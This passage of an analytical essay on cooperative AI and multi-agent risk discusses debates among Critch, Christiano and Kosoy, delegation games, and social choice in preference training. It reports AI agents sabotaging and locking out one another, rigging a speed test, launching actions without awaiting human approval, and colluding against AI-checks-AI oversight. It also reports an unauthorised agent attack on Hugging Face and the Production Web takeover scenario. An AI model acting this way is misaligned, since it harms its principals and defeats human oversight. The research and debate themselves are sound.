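- Understanding is knowing what others want, believe and are likely to do. A car should be able to tell whether a pedestrian who is looking at a phone has noticed it.
- Communication includes understanding a police officer's wave, warning the cars behind about debris, and coordinating with another manufacturer's system closely enough to drive in convoy.
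- Commitment is making promises that others can rely on. One car may let another into its lane only if the second car commits to moving on across the road.
- Institutions are the formal and informal rules that support cooperation. Examples include a congestion charge, or a navigation app that spreads traffic over several routes in a way that gives each driver a reason to keep following its advice.

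Even if the agents for the factories on the river understood each other's earnings perfectly and could talk freely, each would still earn 1 more by overdrawing. They also need a promise that is costly to break, or an institution that changes the payoffs. Software may offer new ways to make such promises, for instance between programs that can read each other's code.

The programme's work on institutions also brings it closest to the view it seems to oppose, that these conflicts are a matter for governance. Dafoe and colleagues count legal systems as institutions, and the tools they want researchers to build include algorithms for group decisions and platforms for social and political life. Research on AI that helps people negotiate or draft agreements, Christiano's favourite kind after alignment, would fit easily into this programme.

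Dafoe and colleagues' second example, preparing for pandemics, better shows the limits of technical work. Countries would gain from sharing vaccines, data and emergency supplies, but each is under great pressure to break its promises in a crisis. They also have to divide the costs even though they differ in expected harm and ability to pay. Better forecasts and monitoring would help with both problems. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that global institutions also have to deal with conflicts of interest, political realities and demands for legitimacy, and they do not expect research to start with problems of this size.

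The document is an agenda, and it describes the field as a bet that bringing several areas of research together will be productive. The field has since developed its own literature, including Conitzer and Oesterheld's *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023). Conitzer and Oesterheld also contributed to the most detailed account so far of how groups of AI agents could fail.

### How groups of agents fail

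That account is by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. It has 44 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. They leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, and sort the rest into three kinds of failure:

- Miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- Conflict, in which agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none.
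- Collusion, in which agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

If both factories overdraw and earn 1 each, that is a conflict in this sense, because both could have earned 3. If factory A overdraws while B limits its use, A earns 4 and B earns nothing. B's owners would be unhappy, but this is not a conflict by this definition, because no other outcome in the table would help B without reducing A's earnings. The definition covers waste and does not address whether the water is divided fairly.

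In one experiment on miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A third model described road scenes to both. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Each specialised model had learned its own country's convention correctly, but the two conventions conflicted.

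The experimenters chose two conventions that were bound to conflict, and on a real road the law already determines which one applies. The result is more relevant where no authority has set a convention, or where agents meet for the first time with no chance to agree on one. In those cases, somebody has to devise a convention before a regulator can impose it.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting one another. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing an objective that clashes with what everyone else wants. This is a substantial argument against leaving these problems to ordinary progress in AI.

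They also name seven risk factors, any of which can lead to these failures:

| Risk factor | What can go wrong | Research they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Private information leads to deception, conflict or miscoordination | Ways to reveal selected information |
| Network effects | A small change in how agents connect alters the behaviour of the whole group | Monitoring and realistic simulation of networks |
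| Selection pressures | Competition and training favour agents that behave badly | Tests against a variety of other agents |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and set off feedback loops | Ways to monitor and stabilise the group |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make believable threats | Limits on the power to commit, and mutual transparency |
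| Emergent agency | Harmless agents combine into a group with new goals or abilities | Ways to intervene on the group as a whole |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new openings for attack | Secure protocols and adversarial tests with many agents |

Companies also keep secrets and people also make threats, but Hammond and colleagues argue that AI differs enough from people and corporations to produce different versions of these problems and different solutions. The clearest difference is that a developer can run millions of copies of one model, and they may all make the same mistake. No employer has a workforce like that, so copying is one answer to Christiano's challenge to name something that existing institutions would miss.

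The evidence for the taxonomy is uneven. It comes from 13 case studies, including the 2010 "flash crash" in American financial markets, as well as earlier research and new experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the work, *New Report* (2025), acknowledged that most of the dynamics described had not yet emerged. Even so, the first recommendation, to develop methods of testing AI systems together, does not need much proof. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers test their systems in isolation, although the systems will interact in use.

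### What the technical view concedes

Sorting a case into this taxonomy can require a political judgement. If the two factories' agents strike the deal that leaves the town without water, the owners would see successful cooperation, but to the town it would look more like collusion. A detector could establish that the agents have an agreement, but someone with authority has to decide whether to allow it.

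Hammond and colleagues write mainly from a technical perspective because of their own expertise, and admit that this perspective is limited. Their governance proposals include restrictions on developing and deploying some systems, new kinds of documentation, liability rules for harms that several agents cause together, and infrastructure for AI agents, such as agent identifiers. They hope governance tools will complement technical advances, and do not suggest that either could replace the other.

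Researchers in technical AI governance already work on the boundary between governance and technical research. Reuel and colleagues listed the field's open problems in 2024, and the two groups overlap, since Reuel, Hammond and Chan contributed to both works. Critch's argument gives these researchers a reason to work on problems before the law requires solutions. Their list adds some of the detail his argument needs, because specific problems, such as how to audit a model or monitor computing power, are easier to act on than a general instruction to anticipate demands.

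Critch went further in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024). He wrote that researchers who want to help humanity feel a strong drive to find a field that is definitely helpful, so that they need not worry about corporate ethics, geopolitics or how others will apply their work. He said that no such field exists, and that this includes technical alignment and technical safety. This is consistent with his 2020 scores, which already depended on a guess about who would use the research. It also applies to the fields he scored highly, since a good method for combining preferences can serve a legislature but also a company that wants its decisions to look democratic.

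A proposal from Google DeepMind closely combines technical research and governance. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from the "patchwork AGI hypothesis", which holds that general capability might first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, none of which is generally capable by itself. They argue that developers should therefore look beyond aligning individual agents. They propose virtual "sandbox" economies, where agents trade behind a barrier that is either closed or lets some transactions through. Market rules, audits, reputation systems and oversight would limit the collective risks.

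Eight months earlier, Shah and colleagues at the same company had left structural risks out of their technical plan. Sébastien Krier is an author of both papers. They are compatible, since one is a plan for a developer's safety work and the other proposes a framework for further research. Tomašev and colleagues treat markets, audits and reputation as things to design and build, whereas Christiano listed markets among the institutions that people already have. Engineers could build such an economy, but someone would still have to decide which agents may enter, what to forbid in the market and how much may pass through the barrier. Those decisions affect people outside the sandbox as soon as the barrier lets anything through.

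### Unjust demands and excluded people

Daniel Filan objected to Critch that many governance demands are unjust or ineffective. This matters because a method for meeting demands can be used to meet bad ones as well as good ones. Filan read Critch's post as broadly in favour of whatever demands people happen to make. Besides regulatory capture, he mentioned rules made by people who neither understand an activity nor care about its legitimate uses. He thought most people would find an example in either the abortion laws of many conservative American states or the gun laws of many liberal ones.

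Filan also disputed Critch's praise for the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. Critch had described it as establishing humanity's bargaining position, at least in Europe, over how technology companies use data. Filan thought this confused Europeans with the European Union. He argued that a company's board and EU regulation keep the company aligned with different interests of different people, and he wanted to know whether the change in who exerts control was an improvement.

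Critch replied that he valued the GDPR because it started a process in which governments, and through them the public, have a say in what companies' systems may infer about people. He said later rules could also restrict manipulation, for example. He defended fairness research similarly, arguing that people fight less when things are fairer. He cared more that researchers were working on fairness than whether they had found the best definition of it. He then accepted Filan's conclusion that researchers should concentrate on demands that are actually legitimate.

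That settles the principle but leaves researchers without a way to apply it. Critch uses "legitimise" to mean showing that a demand is feasible, which obscures the difficulty because a feasible demand can still be unjust. Researchers can choose which problems to work on, but once they publish a method they have little control over which governments use it. Filan's objection is therefore most serious for methods that work equally well for any rule, and less serious for a method that only helps with a narrow, widely accepted one.

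Critch raised the other objection himself. Within multi-agent reinforcement learning, he saw most promise in getting separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, because conflicts between fleets of AI systems could do great damage to bystanders. But he warned that the same research could help machines cooperate or collude while excluding humans. People might gradually lose influence to machines that cooperate better and faster than they do, and the machines might eventually replace them.

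Dafoe and colleagues have the same worry about their whole programme. A group that cooperates well can use that ability to exclude others, and some cooperative capacities are close to coercive ones. An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat. They respond by making these downsides part of the research, and Hammond and colleagues suggest specific directions, including limiting agents' power to commit and keeping humans involved in decisions. It remains unclear whether researchers can separate the useful capacities from the dangerous ones, and Dafoe and colleagues concede that this can be hard.

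In the discussion of Critch's post, Vanessa Kosoy also suggested that if the alignment of individual systems is flawed, it might be better for AI systems to be bad at coordinating. Some safety schemes use one AI to check another, and the check fails if the two collude. So the value of research on cooperation between agents depends partly on how well those agents already serve their principals. Methods that let people inspect what agents have agreed are less likely to help agents collude than methods that only help them reach agreements, and they would be useful even if alignment turned out badly.

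## Would it be enough for each AI system to serve its own principal well?

Suppose researchers have solved single/single alignment, so each factory's agent does exactly what its owners want. Both agents still overdraw, for the reason shown in the earnings table, and each factory earns 1 instead of 3. Replacing one agent with an even more faithful one would not change this outcome.

It is therefore not enough for each agent to serve its principal faithfully when the agents meet only once and can't make binding promises. Most real factories are in a better position, because they share a river for years, can sign contracts and have to obey the law.

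Repetition can be enough. Suppose each agent limits its use for as long as the other does, and overdraws for good after the first violation. An agent that cheats gains 1 this season (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later season (1 instead of 3). If the chance that another season follows is always *d*, the expected number of later seasons is *d*/(1 − *d*). Limiting use is worthwhile when 2*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 1, so *d* must be at least one third. But this assumes that each agent can see what the other drew. If *d* is one half, an agent must notice at least half of all violations to deter the other from cheating. Cooperation also fails if both agents know which season will be the last. Each does better by overdrawing in that season because the other can't retaliate later, so each also does better by overdrawing in the season before, and so on back to the first.

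A contract can work even in a single season. Suppose each factory agrees to pay the other 2 if it overdraws. If the other factory limits, overdrawing now earns 4 − 2 = 2, while limiting earns 3. If the other factory overdraws, limiting earns 0 + 2 = 2, while overdrawing earns only 1 because the two payments cancel out. Any payment above 1 would work, as long as a court can establish who overdrew and make that factory pay. Regulation works the same way if the expected fine is above 1. It can also protect the town, which has no part in the contract or the repeated game.

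None of these arrangements makes the agents more faithful, but a faithful agent has a reason to look for them because its owners would rather earn 3 than 1. Much of the disagreement is over whether faithful agents would find such arrangements in time without research aimed at cooperation.

### The Production Web

Critch's 2021 post describes a scenario in which companies let AI systems take over more and more of their management. The most automated companies negotiate and deliver faster, and they begin to trade mostly with one another. Together with factories that can build almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Company boards can no longer tell whether their firms serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time people agree that the firms' aims are wrong, the firms are too well defended to stop. Eventually people run out of resources that they need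 and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch attributes this to competitive pressure to produce, which persists whichever firms and systems are involved.

Vanessa Kosoy did not see why the story called for a new kind of alignment research, because she thought it described the ordinary kind of failure, in which AI managers do not pursue their owners' goals. Critch replied that he wanted more work in existing fields such as multi-agent reinforcement learning, social choice, fairness and transparency, not a new kind of research. He would not call any of these fields alignment.

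Christiano took Kosoy's objection further by asking why a firm that served its shareholders would aim to maximise production. A faithful firm would also automate, join the trading network and produce efficiently, but would then spend the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted. He also asked why a faithful AI chief executive would not explain to the board where things were heading. If food and oxygen were running short, he would expect faithful systems to work as hard at securing them as at building factories.

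In reply, Critch described how a board might gradually lose control of an AI chief executive that obeys it. At first the AI meets the board regularly, and the board corrects it. The board then notices that these meetings slow the company down, so it tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board, under pressure from competitors, tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law.

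He also argued that alignment is a quantity that research can raise, rather than something a system simply has or lacks. He warned against rounding a number close to 1 up to 1, since 1 to the millionth power is 1, while 0.9999 to the millionth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. His 2020 calculation about systems that repeat an operation a million times rests on the same reasoning. That reasoning matters most where nobody corrects failures, as with the boards in this story, which have given up the meetings at which they corrected them.

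Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he called the system in Critch's story misaligned. He saw a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent in a system that keeps him satisfied with each decision while moving further from what he really wants. He agreed that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining.

I think Christiano is right about the story's ending, because it is hard to see how systems that still served their shareholders could let those shareholders starve. But I think Critch is right about the beginning, where the board overrules the AI's honest warning. Better alignment would have made the warning more reliable, but it would not have removed the board's reason for ignoring it.

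Another commenter suggested that the disagreement may depend on how much work the meetings take. If a small team can check an AI manager properly in a couple of days, the manager starts out only slightly misaligned, and the main danger is that boards will not make even that small effort. If a proper check takes a large fraction of the human effort that training the system took, the system had a serious alignment problem from the start.

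Owners can also get bad results from a system that serves a poor measure of their interests. A firm may raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live, or by ruining another firm whose shares they also own. If one of factory A's owners lives in the town, an agent that maximises her dividends may leave her without water.

### What it costs to stay faithful

Critch's story requires firms that neglect human interests to outcompete firms that serve them. Christiano thought this pressure was far too weak to matter unless single/single alignment turns out to be hard. He estimated that if one owner reinvested 95% of her income while the average owner reinvested 99%, her share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. A simple model in which wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested gives a fall of about 31%, which would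 make the pressure even weaker. Christiano added that taxes usually move much more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny. He worried about an early period in which several AI systems improve quickly and short-sighted firms that pursue only power overtake the rest. He didn't quantify these firms' advantage, and Christiano asked him to explain where it would come from. Without such an explanation, the claim that they would overtake the rest is the weakest step in the argument.

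Carl Shulman, another participant, argued that governments would step in. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan then produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. Shulman thought that this small number of powers could bargain with one another, and that they could give up a lot and still stay ahead of everyone else. AI advisers that did not lie to their governments would warn them of the danger. He concluded that reasonably effective single/single alignment would remove most of the risk, although he allowed that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks anyway. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would enter a race to the bottom on safety that ended in human extinction this century. Both were giving personal judgements.

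One commenter imagined governments handing military decisions to AI systems that are honest and loyal but bad at judging how rivals will respond. The systems recommend automatic retaliation and sincerely tell their governments that it is safe. A crisis sets off the retaliation on both sides, and the war moves too fast for people to stop it. Shulman doubted that any government would irreversibly hand over so much to such incompetent systems, and he expected powerful AI to forecast the risk. The commenter answered that leaders might assume that a system better than they are at most tasks is also better at judging rivals. Testing that assumption might require research on how AI systems handle conflict.

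### Why several systems might need new research

Kosoy did not claim that ordinary alignment research would cover everything. She gave two reasons why a world with many AI systems might need more:

- Several AI systems, each aligned with a different user, may interact in a way that leaves some users worse off and benefits nobody. The overdrawn river is an example. Designing the systems in particular ways might prevent it.
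- Aligned systems may have to compete with unaligned ones that are already in use. Safety would then have to come without any loss of capability. She suspected that this is impossible in its strictest form, so that aligned systems would need a significant head start.

She also thought that a system serving several users would need extra research on how to balance their goals and give them reasons to report those goals honestly.

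She then argued against her own first reason. Once people have AI systems that serve them faithfully, they can ask those systems to design cooperative ones, even if the systems doing the designing are not cooperative. An uncooperative AI also has a reason to make itself cooperative if it thinks there is even a small chance that others will do the same.

In the river example, suppose factory A's agent can change itself so that it limits its water use only if it can confirm that B's agent will too, and otherwise overdraws. If B's agent stays as it was, A still earns 1. If B's agent has made the same change, both earn 3. When the chance that B's agent has made the change is *q*, A expects to earn 1 + 2*q*, which is more than 1 for any positive *q*. If checking B's agent reduces A's earnings by 0.1, the change is worthwhile only when *q* is above 0.05.

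So the argument works if checking is reliable and takes little effort, but it is unclear whether today's systems could do it. If B's agent can pass the check and then overdraw, A earns nothing, so A's agent would be foolish to rely on the check. Kosoy thought more research was needed, but found it plausible that cooperation reduces to single/single alignment. Shulman similarly expected aligned systems to do the technical work on multi-agent learning once they were clever enough. He thought the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, among the people developing AI. Critch had already objected that people would be unable to check the answers.

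### Alignment and capability, for one agent and for several

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, made the difference between serving a principal and working well with others precise enough to calculate. In a delegation game, each principal hands all decisions to one agent, and the agents then interact. The authors measure two things for each agent and two for the group, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

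- Individual alignment is how similar an agent's preferences are to those of its own principal. A score of 1 means identical preferences and 0 means opposite ones.
- Individual capability is how close an agent comes to its own best reply, given what the others do.
- Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are to one another.
- Collective capability is how far the agents get from the worst result of each playing its own best reply towards the highest total they could achieve together. Promises, communication and institutions can all raise it.

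The same person or car may fail in any of these ways. A self-driving car may take the motorway when its passenger prefers the coast road, or may choose a slow route because it plans badly. Two cars that plan well may still cause a jam because they cannot communicate or because their passengers both want the same empty road.

The river's two factories face four possible outcomes: both limit their water use, only B overdraws, only A overdraws, or both overdraw. In that order, Factory A earns 3, 0, 4 and 1. An owner who earned ten times as much in each case, or 5 more in each case, would make the same choices, so the method first removes these differences. Subtracting the average of 2 gives 1, −2, 2 and −1. Dividing by the length of that list (the square root of the sum of the squares, here √10) puts every set of preferences on the same scale. Individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance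 between the resulting lists for the owners and the agent. An agent that wants exactly what its owners want has a distance of 0 and scores 1.

Now compare an agent that wants the highest total for both factories. The totals are 6, 4, 4 and 2, which become 2, 0, 0 and −2 after subtracting the average, and then 0.71, 0, 0 and −0.71. Its distance from factory A's list is 1.05, so its individual alignment is only 0.47. Yet if both factories use agents of this kind, the owners do much better:

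| | Agents that want what their own owners want | Agents that want the highest total |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual alignment** | 1 | 0.47 |
| **Individual capability** | 1 | 1 |
| **Collective alignment** | 0.11 | 1 |
| **Collective capability** | 0 | Nothing left to gain |
| **Each factory earns** | 1 | 3 |

No owner would choose the second kind of agent alone, because factory A would earn nothing if its agent limited its draw while B's overdrew. Critch describes a similar problem, in which boards would all like to change course but none can do so alone.

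The faithful agents in this example lose 2 per factory because they cooperate poorly. If they raised average earnings from 1 to 2, their collective capability would be one half. The conflict itself creates a further gap, because each factory would ideally earn 4 but both can't do so at once. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss from poor cooperation can be almost as large as the game allows, even when every agent is perfectly aligned and perfectly capable by itself. For example, if the 3s in the table become 3.99 and the 1s become 0.01, both agents still overdraw, and each owner loses 3.98 out of a possible range of 4.

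Even perfect alignment and perfect cooperation don't guarantee the best total for the principals. Suppose factory A's agent counts each unit of earnings as 10 and B's agent counts it as 1. Multiplying by 10 doesn't change A's ranking of the outcomes, so both agents still score 1 for individual alignment. But if they cooperate to get the highest total on their own scales, A overdraws and B limits, which scores 40 against 33 for both limiting. A's owners then earn 4 and B's earn nothing. B's agent would be unlikely to accept this deal, but the four measures don't rule it out, so someone still has to decide how much weight each party gets.

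The paper also tests the theory on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each, changing one measure at a time and holding the others at 0.9. The principals did better as each measure rose, and alignment mattered more than capability in these small games. In other simulations, alignment was far easier than capability to estimate from limited observations, which matters for anyone hoping to use the measures on real systems. The model gives each principal exactly one agent and lets only agents act, so it leaves out factory A's quarrelling owners and the town.

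### What happens when agents get incompatible instructions

The closest experiment to the river comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one piece of server software, each in a different programming language, so at most one could succeed. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran each model 120 times, for up to four hours a run.

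All the models tested soon acted as if the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. The researchers sorted the endings into force (one agent locks the others out), passivity (all but one give up), truce, and no settlement. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or no settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although agents using Mythos-class models often locked the others out before restoring their access and making peace.

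Kosoy and Christiano could reasonably call much of this ordinary misalignment. Few owners who ask for new software want their agent to attack a colleague's work, so an agent that does so serves its own principal badly. Newer models did better, which also suggests that better training may remove the problem. Anthropic concluded, however, that neither greater intelligence nor aligning individual agents naturally produces coordination. The experiment alone can't support such a general claim, because the models differed in many ways and the researchers did not isolate what made the newer ones settle.

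A truce can also leave a principal with nothing. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to let a speed contest decide which language to use. The agent assigned Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. When it won, the others abandoned their assigned jobs. A human team would probably have asked whoever commissioned the work, and agents in successful runs often did ask for a person to step in. The experiment therefore also shows the value of having somebody with authority over all three.

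Two smaller experiments by the same researchers are closer to the case where nobody has that authority. In one, agents that could talk to each other played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their earnings, although repeated play can in theory sustain cooperation. In the other, agents shared a computer system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million. The agents were copies of one model or similar models, and more varied agents might not all make the same choice at once.

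### Safe agents in unsafe groups

A property that each agent has on its own may not hold for the group. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows this for corrigibility, which here means an agent's willingness to wait for human approval before acting. A single agent that is unsure what its human overseer wants can do best by waiting, because the overseer can stop a harmful action and allow a good one.

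The example has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and one marketing manager who can stop either. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60 between them. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, but is quite uncertain about both. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses wrongly. If the other campaign is off, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting for permission and 0.48 from launching without it, so each prefers to wait.

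When both campaigns are possible, an agent that waits risks the manager running only the other campaign, which the agent expects to do badly. Each agent can avoid this by launching first. If neither agent picks at random, the only stable outcome is that both launch without asking. By their own estimates, their expected values are then −0.10 and 0.10, compared with 0.39 and 0.40 if both had waited.

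With this much uncertainty, an agent stops wanting to wait once it expects its action to gain more than 0.5, and Agrawal and colleagues chose figures close to that threshold. They also prove that if the value of both actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values, agents that would each wait alone will also wait together. But a small departure from this sum can be enough to stop an agent from waiting. An agent that expects to gain 0.4 would wait, but if acting alongside the other brings an extra 0.15, it expects 0.55 and no longer does. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with several other ways of combining the two values.

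This mathematical result covers agents that choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. It assumes one human overseer, so the agents disagree only in their beliefs. The paper leaves cases with several principals to future work and describes them as likely to be harder. Still, the agents get in each other's way even though they serve the same principal, which weakens the idea that testing each agent separately is enough.

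*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar effect in language models. The researchers compared a single model with a group of agents built on the same model, using ten consulting assignments and two software tasks where the profitable solution conflicted with ethical guidelines. The consulting assignments drew on real US enforcement cases. An AI judge scored how closely each consulting proposal followed the developer's published guidelines, and the researchers measured harmful results directly in the software tasks.

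Groups of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents. Single agents refused some consulting assignments, but about 78% of the ethics gap remained when the researchers excluded refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found the group proposals less ethical, at 0.38 against 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers traced the gap to how the groups divided work. Agents with narrow tasks overlooked ethical limits, and agents that raised concerns by email got no answer and then disappeared from the mailing lists.

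This partly answers Christiano's question about the Production Web, which was how a firm could be misaligned when each AI system inside it was aligned. The way a firm divides work can lead it away from a good goal even if nobody gives it a bad one, though human firms can fail in the same way.

The effect also varied greatly by model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a sepsis treatment task, but stayed at 0.14 in a news recommendation task. Models from OpenAI showed no consistent gap, although the groups built on GPT-5-mini had trouble following instructions at all. So better training of individual models sometimes fixed the group as well, as Kosoy's counter-argument would lead one to hope. The agents in each group shared one goal and one client, so the study does not directly test cases where principals' interests conflict.

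The same limit applies to the July 2026 incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents, working together without permission, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, takes it as evidence that safe behaviour by individual agents often does not carry over to groups. However, the agents may already have been cheating on their task before they joined in, which would weaken that evidence. All of them also served one company, so the incident bears on multi-agent safety but hardly at all on conflict between principals.

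### What result would settle the point

A decisive experiment would put agents from different developers to work for different principals, after testing that each serves its own principal well when alone. The agents would face something like the river, with the power to talk and make offers but no court or regulator. The researchers would record what each principal gained and what a better deal would have given them. They would then change one thing at a time:

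- Replace the agents with newer ones whose training improved only their service to a single principal. If the losses disappear, Kosoy's counter-argument is right in practice. The comparison between two generations of Claude by Shen and colleagues is a good model for this step.
- Keep the agents and give them new technical means of cooperation, such as a way to inspect one another's commitments. If the losses disappear only then, Critch has the better case.
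- Keep the agents and add a contract that a court will enforce, or a fine. If this is enough, Christiano's "default" routes through existing institutions would cover the case.

More than one of these could work, and the choice would then depend on cost and speed.

The Production Web needs different evidence because it concerns how competition affects the people giving the instructions. Researchers could measure how much faster firms grow when their boards stop reviewing AI decisions, and how often those boards later regret it. A firm that grows one percentage point a year more slowly than its rivals takes about 70 years to fall to half its original size relative to them. At ten points, it takes about seven years, and few boards would keep their reviews if their firms fell behind that fast.

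## Combining many people's preferences: what a method can decide

The three owners of factory A share one agent, so their disagreement would remain even if the two factories' agents cooperated perfectly. Someone would still have to combine the three owners' preferences into one instruction. Computational social choice, which Critch scored at 7 out of 10, studies this problem.

### A vote that goes in a circle

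Suppose the agent could follow any of three policies next year. It could overdraw, or it could stay within the factory's limit. The company could also buy a ten-year licence that lets the factory draw somewhat more than the limit and protects it from lawsuits. The owners rank the policies like this:

| Owner | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wants high output this year** | Overdraw | Licence | Limit |
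| **Wants the river to last** | Limit | Overdraw | Licence |
| **Plans to sell soon** | Licence | Limit | Overdraw |

The owner who wants the river to last would rather overdraw for one year than sign the extra water away for ten, so she ranks the licence last. The owner who plans to sell likes the licence because a buyer would not inherit a lawsuit.

Two owners prefer overdrawing to the licence, two prefer the licence to the limit, and two prefer the limit to overdrawing. Whichever policy the company adopts, a majority would prefer another. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a cycle can arise even when every individual's preferences are consistent.

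A cycle gives power to whoever runs the vote. Suppose the factory's manager holds a vote between two policies, then a second vote between the winner and the third policy. The policy she leaves out of the first vote always wins, so she can get any of the three results while counting every vote correctly. If the first vote is between the limit and overdrawing, the limit wins and then loses to the licence. If she wants overdrawing to win, she starts with a vote between the licence and the limit.

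### What two theorems rule out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow, on whose work Korinek and Balwit rely, showed that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that take any set of individual rankings of three or more options and produce one ranking for the group, with no cycles. He asked whether such a rule could meet three conditions:

- If everyone ranks one option above another, the group does too.
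- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Arrow proved that no rule that always produces a ranking meets all three. Majority voting between pairs of options meets them, but it sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related result. It covers any rule that picks a single winner without using chance and under which at least three options could win. Unless one person's first choice always wins, any such rule will sometimes let somebody get a result she likes better by misreporting her ranking.

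Both theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible set of rankings, but individual votes can still go well, and there are several ways round the theorems. A majority vote between only two options meets Arrow's conditions and gives nobody a reason to lie. People's preferences may also have a helpful structure. Suppose the owners vote only on how many units of water to draw each day. Their ideal amounts are 4, 6 and 10, and each owner likes an amount less the further it is from her ideal. If the company adopts the middle answer, 6, the owner who wants 10 gains nothing by claiming to want 20. If it adopted the average instead, that claim would raise the result from 6.67 to exactly the 10 she wants.

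Choosing the median answer over the average is a good example of what technical work can contribute. But it helps only because someone reduced the question to a single number, which excluded the ten-year licence as an option.

The company could also draw lots to pick one owner and adopt her first choice, so nobody would have a reason to lie. Arrow's theorem applies only to rankings, so a rule might do better if it took into account how strongly each person felt, measured on a scale that allows comparison between people. But people would then have a reason to exaggerate.

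### Training on people's comparisons is already a vote

Companies that train chatbots have been combining preferences for years, mostly without describing it that way. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. The developer fits a scoring model to these choices, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Under the usual formula, a person prefers an answer with score *u* to one with score *v* with probability eᵘ/(eᵘ + eᵛ). This assumes that everyone shares one scale and that any disagreement is noise.

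Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the disagreement is real, the scores put the options in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is, in effect, the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others. Halpern and colleagues trace versions of this result back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players.

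This happens because fitting the formula adjusts the scores until each option's predicted average share of wins equals its average share in the data. An option's predicted share rises with its score, so the option with the highest average share gets the highest score.

Now suppose factory A has 100 shareholders in place of three owners. Of these, 55 think like the owner who wants high output, and rank overdrawing above the licence and the licence above the limit. The other 45 think like the owner who plans to sell, and rank the licence above the limit and the limit above overdrawing. The developer trains the agent on their comparisons, showing every pair of policies equally often:

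| Policy | Prefer it to the other two, on average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| **Licence** | 72.5% | 1.52 |
| **Overdraw** | 55% | 0.99 |
| **Limit** | 22.5% | 0 |

The agent learns to favour the licence, although overdrawing is the first choice of 55 shareholders and would beat either alternative by 55 votes to 45. The fitted scores underestimate the share of shareholders who prefer overdrawing to the licence, at 37%, and overestimate the share who prefer it to the limit, at 73%. These two estimates average 55%, which is the true share in both cases.

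The licence may well be the better choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 45 people rank overdrawing last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support, which can produce good compromises but also bland answers. But the developer may not know that a choice between these two ideas of fairness has been made.

Seemingly minor technical decisions can also reverse the result. If the developer leaves out the limit, overdrawing wins by 55 to 45, even though every shareholder prefers the licence to the limit. If the developer picks the policies to compare at random, the licence wins only when the limit makes up more than a tenth of them. This dependence on the limit breaks Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Language models are especially prone to this problem because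 developers generate the answers that people compare, often by sampling from the model itself. Including several rewordings of one answer can change the score of a quite different one.

Data cleaning can have the same effect. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers treat the minority's answers in a split vote as noise and train only on the majority's. The result follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Overdrawing wins two, the licence one and the limit none, so the same 100 people now get an agent that overdraws.

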